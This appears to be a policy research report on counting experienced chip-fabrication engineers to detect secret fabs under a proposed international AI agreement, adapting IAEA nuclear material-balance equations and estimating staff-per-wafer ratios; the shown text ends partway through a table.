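# Workforce accounting as a limit on a state's undeclared chip fabrication

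## What counting chip engineers is meant to show

Workforce accounting is a proposed way to check whether a state makes computer chips in secret factories. The checker estimates how many experienced chip-manufacturing engineers the state has, subtracts those who work in known places, and asks what the rest are doing. The idea comes from research on international agreements to limit advanced artificial intelligence. Such agreements would mostly work by controlling hardware, because frontier AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips. In *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) already wrote of tens of thousands for a single developer's work. A state with a secret factory could accept limits on those chips and still add to its stock.

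No agreement in force limits chip fabrication. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China under their own rules, but China has not agreed to any limit on what its factories make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would allow such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

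### From wafer to AI chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Machines lay a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto that layer (photolithography) and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines clean the surface, polish it flat and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The wafer repeats this cycle dozens of times, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them. After many hundreds of steps over two or three months, it holds a grid of identical chips.

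Cutting, testing and packaging follow, usually in other plants. For an AI chip, packaging includes mounting the processor next to stacks of fast memory (five or six in Nvidia's H100). The memory comes from separate fabs with their own staff, so a state producing AI chips in secret would have to obtain memory too.

Engineers sort chip manufacturing technology into generations called process nodes, such as 7 nm. Nodes with smaller numbers fit more transistors into the same area and are harder to manufacture, though the number no longer measures any feature on the chip. SMIC, a leading Chinese contract chipmaker, reached volume production of a 7 nm-class process in 2023, five years after Taiwan's TSMC, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. Reaching a node is also a matter of degree, because some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work is called the yield. A single defect can ruin a chip,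 so large chips fail more often than small ones, and AI processors are among the largest chips made.

Fabs run around the clock, every day of the year, because their machines make up most of their cost and earn nothing while idle. Wafers also spoil if they wait too long between certain steps. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers 1,840 of them, so keeping one post always filled takes nearly five employees. Operators and technicians hold most of these posts, while many engineers work days and take turns on call at night. *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022) gives a usual staff of about 3,000 for a fab that makes logic chips, the class that includes AI processors.

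### The people who are hard to replace

Workforce accounting concerns only part of that staff. Process engineers are responsible for individual steps, such as etching or deposition. They set the recipe (temperatures, gas flows, times, doses of light) and keep adjusting it so that wafers come out alike and with few defects. Equipment engineers work out why a machine has started to drift, decide when it needs maintenance, and adjust machines of the same model to give the same result, which they do not do by default. Yield engineers start from failed chips and work backwards through test results and microscope images to the step or machine that caused the fault. The specialists a checker would count are people with experience in these three jobs. The count excludes operators, the technicians who install, calibrate and repair equipment, and chip designers, who may never enter a fab.

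*Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the American fabrication workforce. Applying that share to Hunt's figure of 3,000 workers per fab gives a rough estimate of just under 1,200 scientists and engineers. The number of specialists must be lower, since the 1,200 include newcomers and people in other lines of work, such as computer scientists.

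The method depends on these skills being slow to acquire. Hunt writes that recent graduates need years of training under more senior manufacturing engineers. He expects companies such as TSMC to send their own employees to any fab they open in the United States, because much of what those employees know is best taught on the job. Karsten and Koslosky cite a 2023 US government survey in which companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically need only one or two years of extra training. The two estimates probably measure different things, since a couple of years may make someone useful on a line that already runs well, whereas starting a new line takes people who have seen problems on an earlier one. That experience builds up slowly, partly because the steps interact and the final test comes late. An engineer who changes an early step in a three-month process, and waits for the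 finished chips before trying again, gets about four attempts a year.

Job titles and degrees are therefore poor guides to who counts. In Hunt's American data, the semiconductor industry employs 8.6 percent of electrical and electronics engineers and 3.5 percent of materials engineers. The rest could not run an etch process in a fab, at least not soon. The specialist pool, meaning all the specialists available to a state wherever they now work, is much smaller than the number of people with a suitable education. Nearly all of its members have spent time in a fab, so the pool can in principle be counted, but a state might also enlarge it unnoticed by training extra people in its declared fabs.

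### What a remainder could mean

Suppose a state has declared its fabs under an agreement and opened them to checks, and a checker knows the size of the state's pool of chip engineers. The checker subtracts the people who staff the declared fabs, then those whose jobs elsewhere can be verified, for instance at equipment makers and universities. Anyone left over is an unaccounted specialist. (Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium.) A few are expected, since engineers retire early, emigrate or go into finance. A large remainder needs explaining, and one possible explanation is that the missing people work in a secret fab. A small remainder does not rule out a secret fab, because the checker may have underestimated the pool.

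Planners already do this calculation in the opposite direction, from wafers to people. McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) estimates that the new capacity companies had announced for the United States, about 2.9 million wafers, would require about 107,000 full-time jobs between 2020 and 2029. A 10 percent error would hardly matter to someone planning college places, but for a checker estimating wafers from people, it amounts to about 10,700 people, enough to staff three and a half fabs of the size Hunt describes.

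Vacancies cause a subtler error. Karsten and Koslosky report that 5 percent of engineering positions in the American industry were vacant in 2022. A checker who assumed that every declared job was filled would overcount the engineers at the declared fabs, and the same number of engineers could work at an undeclared fab without causing a discrepancy in the count.

How much error is tolerable depends on what the checker wants to conclude. The strongest conclusion, that no secret fab exists, requires the remainder plus its uncertainty to be smaller than the minimum crew, which is the fewest people who can run a fab at a given process node, however little it makes. If a country had 20,000 specialists and the minimum crew were 400, both invented figures, the count would have to be right to within 2 percent. A year or two of unrecorded emigration and career changes could cause an error that large.

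A checker could instead set a ceiling on how many wafers a month any hidden fab could start. The checker takes the largest remainder that the errors allow, assumes that all of those people work in secret, and converts them into wafers using the staffing of ordinary fabs. Bad data raise the ceiling but don't invalidate it. The ceiling is useful only if it lies below the amount of hidden production that would threaten the agreement, and its accuracy depends on the conversion. If a secret fab needed half as many people per wafer as a commercial one, it could make twice as many wafers as the ceiling allows.

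The least demanding use of a count is to pick out anomalies that deserve an inspection. Suppose 150 etch and lithography engineers leave one company within a year and turn up at no known employer. A checker could notice this without knowing the national total, and would lose only some time and goodwill if the explanation were innocent. But the disappearance wouldn't show where the engineers now work, which makes it hard to act on. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year per country and requires an executive council to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China are the council's founding members, so each could apparently block a visit to its own territory. An unexplained group of engineers would more plausibly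 lead to a request for information, which the draft also provides for, or help inspectors choose between sites already under suspicion for other reasons.

### Who has proposed it

The literature on AI agreements mostly just lists this kind of tracking among other measures. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals and found monitoring of researchers' employment in only two. Aaron Scher of MIRI is the first author of both proposals.

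The earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), covers the subject in three sentences. It estimates that "hundreds to thousands" of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. It adds that a state would find it very hard to build up advanced chip production without these people, and that "various measures", which it does not describe, could confirm that none of them is working on a covert project. The estimate spans three professions and cannot cover every experienced fab engineer, since three ordinary fabs together employ more than 3,000 scientists and engineers. Scher and Thiergart presumably have in mind an elite small enough for an agency to track by name. Tracking shows where particular people are, but it fails if the state trains others to do their work. A workforce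 balance instead counts everyone with the relevant experience, and it fails if the totals are too rough.

The draft treaty has more detail, but nearly all of it concerns AI researchers. Its Article IX provides for interviewing them, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. They write only that monitoring "could be extended" to chip engineers if states will bear the cost. They suggest watching the manufacturing companies as a cheaper alternative, arguing that a small rogue group could not build a fab without the rest of the industry. That argument is weaker against a government, which can direct its own suppliers.

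The commentary is also hard to reconcile with the articles. Article VIII restricts research into better fabrication of AI-relevant chips, so Article IX would already seem to cover people who develop new processes, but not engineers who run existing ones. A secret fab could not operate without those engineers.

Scher and colleagues count 896,000 staff across ten hardware companies and guess that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. The larger figure includes the entire workforces of Samsung and Huawei, most of whom have nothing to do with wafers. The number of experienced fab engineers must lie somewhere between the two figures, which is too wide a range for any workforce balance.

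Other proposals rely on chip-industry or AI personnel without counting them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They designed these layers to catch misuse that involves thousands of existing AI chips and lasts for months, so secret fabs are only marginally relevant to their subject. They consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A staffing estimate would help at least with the number. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures aimed directly at chip manufacturing, including surveillance for new construction, controls on equipment and materials, on-site inspections and verified shutdowns,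 which concern buildings, machines and output.

The best reason to count chip engineers as well as tracking equipment is that a new fab will still need experienced people if China can eventually make its own lithography machines, whereas outsiders will learn less from equipment controls. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They also point out that the supply chain is narrow, with a single Dutch company, ASML, making the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. That monopoly may not last. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), a summary of a Reuters investigation, former ASML engineers have built a prototype EUV machine in China, though a prototype is a long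 way from a working fab. The engineers worked under false names, so a workforce count could miss people like them.

We have not yet found a published study that completes the calculation from the size of a specialist pool to a limit on hidden wafer output.

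## The balance equation taken from nuclear accounting

No count of chip engineers will balance exactly, so an inspector needs a rule for deciding when the discrepancy is too large to be an error. Nuclear inspectors have such a rule because plants that process plutonium also end the year with totals that don't match, and inspectors have had to work out which mismatches could hide a theft.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material from them to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the terms used to account for this material, most of which have a counterpart in a count of people.

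### How inspectors balance plutonium

Inspectors start by drawing a boundary around a plant or part of one. The enclosed space is a material balance area, and it must be possible to measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period, usually a year, and then records what comes in and what goes out. The opening stock plus additions minus removals gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. At the end of the period the operator takes stock again. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the gap between the two figures:

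MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock. In a hypothetical example, an area that opens with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should hold 70 kg. If the operator measures only 68 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Each period opens with the stock measured at the end of the previous one, so the next period starts at 68 kg.

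When the material consists of countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. MUF is almost never zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks to the equipment and every instrument is slightly off. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, σ, which they calculate by combining the measurement errors of all four terms. The IAEA's expected values for σ, as a share of the material, range from 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant to 1 percent at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The expected value for waste stores is 25 percent.

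The IAEA calls the amount of missing material that matters a significant quantity. It is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg, both for a laboratory and for the largest plant in the world.

### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

When nobody has taken anything, MUF still varies from year to year, and inspectors usually assume that it follows a bell curve centred on zero. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of such years, they set the alarm level at 1.645σ, because 5 percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre.

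Now suppose that someone removes exactly 1.645σ of plutonium. The whole curve moves up by that amount, so its centre sits on the alarm level and inspectors miss half of all such thefts. To catch 95 percent of them, the true loss has to lie another 1.645σ higher. The detection threshold, meaning the smallest true gap that the check would notice with these probabilities, is therefore

1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

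Stricter standards raise the threshold. With the IAEA's example false-alarm probability of 1 percent and the detection probability still at 95 percent, it would be about 3.97σ.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was designed for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. He assumed a measurement error of 1 percent and one stocktaking a year, and calculated a threshold of 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities (recounted in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

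The arithmetic is correct. It implies that about 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year, making up 0.9 percent of the fuel, and that material unaccounted for (MUF) has a standard deviation of about 75 kg. The IAEA still expects a 1 percent error for this type of plant. A thief who took one bomb's worth would shift MUF by only a tenth of a standard deviation, raising the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

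Defenders of the inspections reply that inspectors supplement the balance with seals, cameras and barriers, known as containment and surveillance, and compare a plant's pipework with its declared design during construction. They argue that plutonium has to leave the building by some route, and that inspectors can watch the routes even if they cannot measure the contents to a tenth of a percent. This is a fair answer to the charge that 246 kg could be taken out unnoticed, but it replaces a calculated probability with a judgement about whether the inspectors have found every route.

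Instruments also fail, as a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, showed in 2005. According to Lyman, about 190 kg of plutonium in solution escaped from a pipe while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. Staff got their first warning from the accounts, eight months after the leak began, when they noticed that the amount of plutonium received no longer matched the amount shipped.

### The same equation for engineers

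Others have already suggested this kind of subtraction for AI hardware. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose comparing a region's imports of advanced chips with the known needs of its declared facilities, and treating a large excess as a sign of a violation. They note that a state could evade the comparison by making its chips at home. A count of engineers is aimed at that gap, and its equation is

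U = P + G − A − D

P is the specialist pool at the start of the period. G is the number of people who enter it, mostly by gaining enough experience, and A is the number who leave it through death, retirement, emigration or a change of career. D is the number of specialists whom the checker can locate in declared fabs or other verified jobs at the end of the period. U is the number of specialists left unaccounted for. The balance area here is a whole country, and D takes the place of the closing stock.

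If the errors in the four terms are independent, they combine as squares:

σ(U)² = σ(P)² + σ(G)² + σ(A)² + σ(D)²

The errors in all four terms add up, even though the equation subtracts two of the terms, because an error in a subtracted number distorts the result as much as an error in an added one. All figures in the table below are made up, and they continue the example of the invented country with 20,000 specialists and a minimum crew of 400.

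| Term | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| P, opening pool | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| G, entrants | 2,000 | 300 |
| A, leavers | 1,000 | 200 |
| D, verified jobs | 20,400 | 200 |
| U, unaccounted | 600 | about 1,080 |

The remainder of 600 is larger than a minimum crew, but it is weak evidence of a secret fab because it is well below the alarm level, which is about 1,780 people at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The detection threshold is about 3,560 people, or almost nine minimum crews. If the country put 400 specialists into a secret fab, the chance of an alarm would be about 10 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require reducing the standard deviation to about 120 people, or 0.6 percent of the pool.

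The threshold describes how good the check is before anyone has counted. Once the checker has a result, an upper limit on the true remainder is more useful. Here that limit is 600 plus 1.645σ, or about 2,380 people at 95 percent confidence. To get a ceiling on hidden wafer output, the checker would convert this limit into wafers.

In this example, the error in the opening pool accounts for 85 percent of the combined variance. Halving it would cut the standard deviation from 1,080 to about 650, while halving the other three errors would cut it only to about 1,020. A checker with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on finding out how many specialists there were at the start.

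Assuming that the errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong. If the checker applies the same overgenerous definition of a specialist to the pool and to the declared fabs, both figures are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the checker estimates both the pool and the entrants from the same inflated statistics, the errors add up, because the equation adds those terms. A serious calculation would have to estimate these correlations.

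A version of Miller's difficulty applies here, because errors in counting people tend to grow with the number of people, whereas a minimum crew stays the same size. Suppose the only error is in the estimate of the opening pool, which has a standard deviation of 5 percent. In a country with 1,000 specialists, the threshold is about 165 people, well below a crew of 400. In a country with 20,000, it is about 3,290. The method would work best on states with small chip industries, which are also least able to build an advanced fab in secret.

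### Errors that remain after averaging

The IAEA distinguishes random from systematic measurement error. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Systematic error, or bias, stays the same throughout a series of measurements, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

If four surveys of the same pool each have a random error of 1,000 people, their average has a random error of 500. But if all four count senior technicians as engineers and so come out 2,000 too high, the average is also 2,000 too high. Agreement between the surveys might then give the checker false confidence, particularly if they all drew on the same industry association's figures.

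Nuclear laboratories look for bias by measuring a standard, a sample whose content they already know. A checker could similarly count the specialists at one declared fab person by person and compare the total with the survey estimate for that fab. If the survey estimate is 10 percent too high, the checker can correct for that bias elsewhere. The correction is least certain for the engineers the method is supposed to find, because they work outside the declared fabs and have other employers and job titles.

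Comparing successive years can remove a constant bias altogether. Suppose the checker estimates the pool once and then carries it forward, adding each year's entrants and subtracting each year's leavers. The change in the remainder from the first year to the second is

U₂ − U₁ = G₂ − A₂ − (D₂ − D₁)

The opening pool and its error have dropped out. In the invented country, the standard deviation of this change is about 460 people if the errors in D are independent from year to year, and the threshold falls from about 3,560 to about 1,500. If the errors in D are themselves a constant bias, they cancel too and the threshold is lower still. But a secret workforce of constant size also cancels, so a comparison between years can reveal a state that starts to staff a hidden fab after the records begin, but not a crew that was already at work.

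The balance equation also works much better against a sudden move (which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion) than a gradual one (protracted diversion). If 1,500 specialists disappear into secret work within one year, the checker has about a 95 percent chance of noticing. If 150 disappear every year for ten years, the chance of an alarm in any single year is about 9 percent, not much higher than the 5 percent false-alarm rate. The checker could compare the last year with the first to look for all 1,500 at once, but the random errors in ten years of counting entrants and leavers would add up to about 1,170 people, so the chance of detection would be only about 36 percent. Relying on the ten yearly tests would also give an honest country about a 40 percent chance of being wrongly accused at least once over the decade.

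Bias in the flows makes a slow diversion even harder to recognise. If 150 engineers a year emigrate without appearing in any record, the remainder grows by 150 a year, just as it would if they had gone to a secret fab. Lyman describes a similar case at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Powder stuck to the equipment after the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The instrument that measured the stuck powder had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or about 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was inside the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator shut the plant down, recovered the powder and replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it reported that the MUF was below 10 kg.

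A nuclear operator can settle the matter this way because the plutonium is somewhere inside a known building. An inspector counting engineers cannot take an equivalent inventory. D covers only the people already located, so the pool carried forward to the next year is a book figure that nobody has measured. A new national survey would replace that figure with a fresh estimate, but it would also bring back the large error in P that comparing years had removed.

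### Where engineers differ from plutonium

Some differences between people and nuclear material matter less than they seem to. Training creates new specialists, just as reactors create plutonium, which inspectors record as nuclear production and can calculate from a reactor's operating records. But no physical law ties the number of new specialists to anything an inspector can measure. Two fabs with the same output may turn juniors into capable process engineers at very different speeds.

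There is also no clear moment at which someone becomes a specialist. The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem with uranium, since its full accounting procedures begin only when the material is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, but a laboratory can test purity. For engineers, the checker would need a rule such as five years' experience in a fab. If 2,500 people had between four and five years, lowering the threshold to four would add all of them to the pool. Much of that change would cancel because most of those people work in declared fabs and would enter both P and D, but the part due to people who work elsewhere would remain.

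Plutonium is also far more interchangeable than engineers. It does not matter which 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but 400 missing engineers could not run a fab if they were all etch specialists. A single total therefore exaggerates what some groups could do and may hide a smaller, well-balanced team. Separate balances for lithography, etching and yield analysis would help, though each would rest on less data. People can also stand in for one another to some degree. A few veterans can supervise many juniors, and a state short of equipment engineers can use experienced technicians. Unlike a kilogram of plutonium, an engineer can contribute in two places, for example by holding a verified job and advising a secret fab at weekends.

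Containment is also weaker. A reprocessing plant keeps its material behind thick shielding, while a fab's employees go home every day and may change employers without telling any inspector. The IAEA matches the shipping record of each nuclear transfer with the receipt record. An inspector tracking engineers would have to match departures from one company with arrivals at another, and a person who leaves for a job outside the industry may produce no second record.

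Inspectors can normally test MUF against zero, but the checker has to test U against an expected number of innocent absences, which is itself uncertain. If the invented country could expect 500 such absences, give or take 250, the alarm level would start from 500 and the combined standard deviation would rise slightly, to about 1,110. A larger concern is that the state has an incentive to exaggerate the expected number.

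The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for recorded losses, discards and corrections that an operator can use to bring MUF to a convenient value if nobody verifies them. Retirements and emigration could be used the same way in a workforce balance. If a state hides 500 specialists and reports 500 extra leavers, U does not change. Padding, or declaring more staff at a known fab than work there, has the same effect through D, and a checker can discover it only by counting the people at the fab.

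Explanations given after the fact are hard to judge even when they concern physical material. Lyman reports that in January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured a cumulative 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the quantities in the waste and casings so exactly. A state that had to explain 600 missing engineers could give a similar breakdown, and the checker would have to trace the supposed emigrants and retirees one at a time.

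An accurate balance can also miss people who never entered it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A secret plant supplied with undeclared uranium leaves the accounts of every declared plant in order. Similarly, a secret fab staffed by foreigners, or by people who trained in an earlier secret fab, would leave U unchanged. Engineers also leave no trace like the radiation that inspectors can measure at a suspect nuclear site. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

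Unlike powders and liquids, specialists can be identified by name. Keeping a register of them would be more like accounting for sealed fuel assemblies, where each missing item has to be explained, and the error of a national survey would no longer matter. However, the register would miss any specialist who was never added to it.

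## How many people a fab needs per wafer

A workforce balance produces a number of people, but a limit on AI hardware would apply to wafers or chips. To convert between them, a checker needs a staffing ratio, the number of people a fab employs per 1,000 wafers it can start in a month. Chipmakers publish enough to estimate this ratio for all staff, but they don't report specialists separately, so the specialist ratio is partly a guess.

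### Putting the companies on one scale

Most fabs process wafers 200 mm or 300 mm in diameter, which the industry calls 8-inch and 12-inch. Chinese foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) add up the two sizes in "8-inch equivalents". Because a wafer's area grows with the square of its diameter, one 300 mm wafer counts as (300/200)², or 2.25, 8-inch equivalents.

SMIC (2026) reported a monthly capacity of 1,096,500 wafers in 8-inch equivalents for the second quarter of 2026, or about 487,000 wafers of 300 mm after dividing by 2.25. Its report on the first half of the year put its 2,420 research and development staff at 11.9 percent of all employees, which implies a workforce of about 20,300. SMIC therefore employs about 42 people per 1,000 wafers of monthly 300 mm capacity.

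The table compares this with rounded figures that three other foundries published for 2024: TSMC and UMC of Taiwan, and GlobalFoundries of the United States. The last four rows use the jobs and capacity that TSMC promised when it announced plants abroad.

| Company or plant | People | Wafers a month (300 mm) | People per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, mid-2026 | 20,300 | 487,000 | 42 |
| UMC, 2024 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 50 |
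| TSMC, 2024 | 84,000 | 1,420,000 | 59 |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | 13,000 | 175,000 (shipped) | 74 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, two fabs (2024 plan) | 3,400 | 100,000 | 34 |
| Dresden, Germany (2023 plan) | 2,000 | 40,000 | 50 |
| Arizona, first fab (2020 plan) | 1,600 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Arizona, two fabs (2022 plan) | 4,500 | 50,000 | 90 |

The company rows include people who don't work in production. At the end of 2025 SMIC had 19,952 employees, of whom 16,113 worked in operations and production. Counting only those lowers its ratio for that date from 42 to 34, the same as the ratio planned for Kumamoto. The plant rows, by contrast, are forecasts by a company that was negotiating for subsidies and had reason to promise many jobs.

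Stated capacity is also an imprecise guide to how many wafers a fab produces. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, averaged 106.1 percent of its stated capacity in 2025, according to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026). SMIC's utilisation rate for the second quarter of 2026 was 93.7 percent, but the wafers it shipped were only 87 percent of its stated capacity. Dividing SMIC's workforce by shipments would raise its ratio from 42 to 48. The GlobalFoundries figure is high partly because it counts shipments in a year when many of the company's machines stood idle. An agreement would have to settle on one measure, preferably wafers started, before anyone compared declared fabs.

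Estimates of staff per fab are of little use here without a figure for wafer capacity. Hunt assumes 3,000 workers for a logic fab and 6,000 for a fab that makes DRAM, the main type of computer memory, but gives no capacity for either. A staff of 3,000 works out to 150 people per 1,000 monthly wafer starts in a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, and 43 in one that starts 70,000. Memory fabs tend to be large, so a DRAM fab does not necessarily need more people per wafer than a logic fab.

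### How much similar fabs differ

Some of the spread in the table comes from differences in products and bookkeeping, but the rest would probably remain if every fab made the same chip. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996) describes a programme that Robert Leachman and David Hodges ran at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1990s. Their team gathered several years of production data from fabs in the United States, Asia and Europe, then visited the plants and interviewed staff from operators to general managers.

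Layers per worker per day is a fairer measure than finished wafers for comparing labour productivity between fabs with different products. Each pass through photolithography counts as one layer, and a wafer that goes through 20 times takes roughly twice the work of one that goes through 10 times.

The fabs Leachman and Hodges studied used much the same equipment and processes, yet defect density, the output of the main machines and the time a wafer spent in production varied by factors of three to five. They linked good results to information systems, the organisation of work, process improvement and production control. Labour productivity partly depends on the same things, because scrapped wafers and idle machines use up working hours without adding output.

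The spread is probably narrower now, because operators in many of those fabs carried wafers between machines by hand and competition has since closed some of the weaker plants. However, a secret fab would face no competitors, and a checker couldn't know how well it was managed. Correcting for process node and size therefore can't eliminate the uncertainty.

### From all staff to specialists

The best breakdown of jobs inside a fab comes from American figures. Scientists and engineers hold 39 percent of foundry jobs. Karsten and Koslosky put nearly half of foundry jobs in a group made up mainly of technicians, and report that 82 percent of the jobs in that group required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. Managers, sales staff and administrators would make up most of the rest.

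Hunt gives a more detailed breakdown for a wider industry that includes makers of other electronic components. About 60,000 of its 185,000 workers (33 percent) were engineers, not counting software developers. The largest named groups were materials engineers (12,949), electrical and electronics engineers (10,932) and mechanical engineers (10,658). Hunt thinks the share of engineers is higher in advanced fabs, and suggests it may be half at the leading edge. Almost half of TSMC's employees had at least a master's degree in 2018.

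SMIC's reported workforce looks similar. At the end of 2025, 40 percent of its employees had a master's degree or doctorate, another 36 percent had a bachelor's degree, and 24 percent had less education. But SMIC groups process engineers with 15 years' experience and newly hired operators together as operations and production staff, so that category doesn't show how many specialists it has.

Estimating how many engineers are specialists takes two more steps, both of which rest on judgement. The first excludes engineers who look after buildings, software or customers rather than processes, equipment or yield. The second excludes those with too little experience, and age gives a rough idea of how many there are. In mid-2026, 964 of SMIC's 2,420 research and development staff, nearly 40 percent, were under 30. Someone who finishes a master's degree at 25 has less than five years' experience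 before turning 30, so a rule requiring five years would exclude most of the staff under that age.

The estimates below multiply the three shares. The figures in the second and third rows are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers among all staff | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| Engineers in the three relevant jobs | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Of those, people with enough experience | 50% | 60% | 75% |
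| Specialists among all staff | 8% | 15% | 30% |

For all staff, 30, 50 and 90 people per 1,000 wafers are reasonable low, middle and high values. The low value is slightly below Kumamoto's 34 because of wafer size, as explained below. Multiplying these values by the specialist shares gives 2.4, 7.5 and 27 specialists per 1,000 wafers. The low and high results each combine two extremes that are unlikely to occur together, so 4, 8 and 16 make a better working range. A declared fab could replace these guesses with a count by opening its personnel files.

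### What moves the ratio

Overestimating the ratio of people to wafers is a worse error than underestimating it, because the checker will then underestimate how many wafers a given number of missing engineers could produce and may dismiss a real threat. Underestimating the ratio only sets the ceiling on hidden output higher than necessary.

**Process node.** Advanced chips have more layers, and a fab without EUV machines has to print some of the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds etching, cleaning and measurement, which means more machines to maintain. TSMC's plans are consistent with this, with a ratio of 34 to 50 for the mostly older processes in Kumamoto and Dresden and 80 to 90 for the 5 nm-class and 3 nm processes planned for Arizona. The plants also differ in size and country, so the process may not explain the whole gap. SMIC's average includes much older production, so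 it probably understates the staff a 7 nm fab needs and overstates how much a hidden one could make with a given workforce.

Small fabs need more people per wafer than large ones because every fab needs somebody who understands each type of machine, whether it owns two of them or twenty. Suppose a fab needs 600 people regardless of output and another 30 for every 1,000 wafers a month. At 100,000 wafers a month it employs 3,600 people, or 36 per 1,000 wafers. At 20,000 it employs 1,200, or 60 per 1,000. Applying a large commercial fab's ratio to the headcount of a small secret fab therefore overestimates its output. The ratio fails completely near the minimum crew, where cutting output no longer reduces staff.

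Companies hire well before new machines produce anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found American chipmakers hiring in anticipation of federal subsidies as early as June 2021, over a year before the CHIPS Act passed. A growing company therefore temporarily has more workers per wafer. A checker who applied its ratio to a hidden fab already running steadily would underestimate the fab's output, which is the more dangerous error.

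**Wafer size.** A 200 mm wafer takes about as much labour to move, process and inspect as a 300 mm wafer, but has less than half the area. If the labour were equal, a 200 mm line would need 2.25 times as many people per 300 mm equivalent. If 30 percent of SMIC's capacity, measured by area, were on 200 mm lines, its overall ratio of people to wafer output would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.25, or 1.375, times the ratio in its 300 mm fabs. An overall figure of 42 would then mean about 30 in the 300 mm fabs, which are the ones that resemble an AI chip plant. A checker who used the company average would again underestimate hidden output.

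The 30 percent is a guess. SMIC earned 21.8 percent of its wafer revenue from 200 mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026, and smaller wafers usually bring in less revenue per unit area, so their share of capacity is probably higher than 21.8 percent.

### Automation and drift

In modern 300 mm fabs, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes the boxes. Older fabs employed operators for much of this work. A ratio of people to wafers measured in one year therefore goes out of date, and SMIC's recent figures show roughly how quickly. The employee numbers up to 2024 come from Stock Analysis' *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (HKG:0981)*, a financial data page. Gizmochina's *SMIC is seeing a significant year on year increase in its revenue* (2024) gives the capacity for early 2024, and TrendForce, a market research firm,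 reports the capacity for the end of 2025 and the increase over the previous year.

| Date | Employees | Wafers a month (300 mm) | People per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
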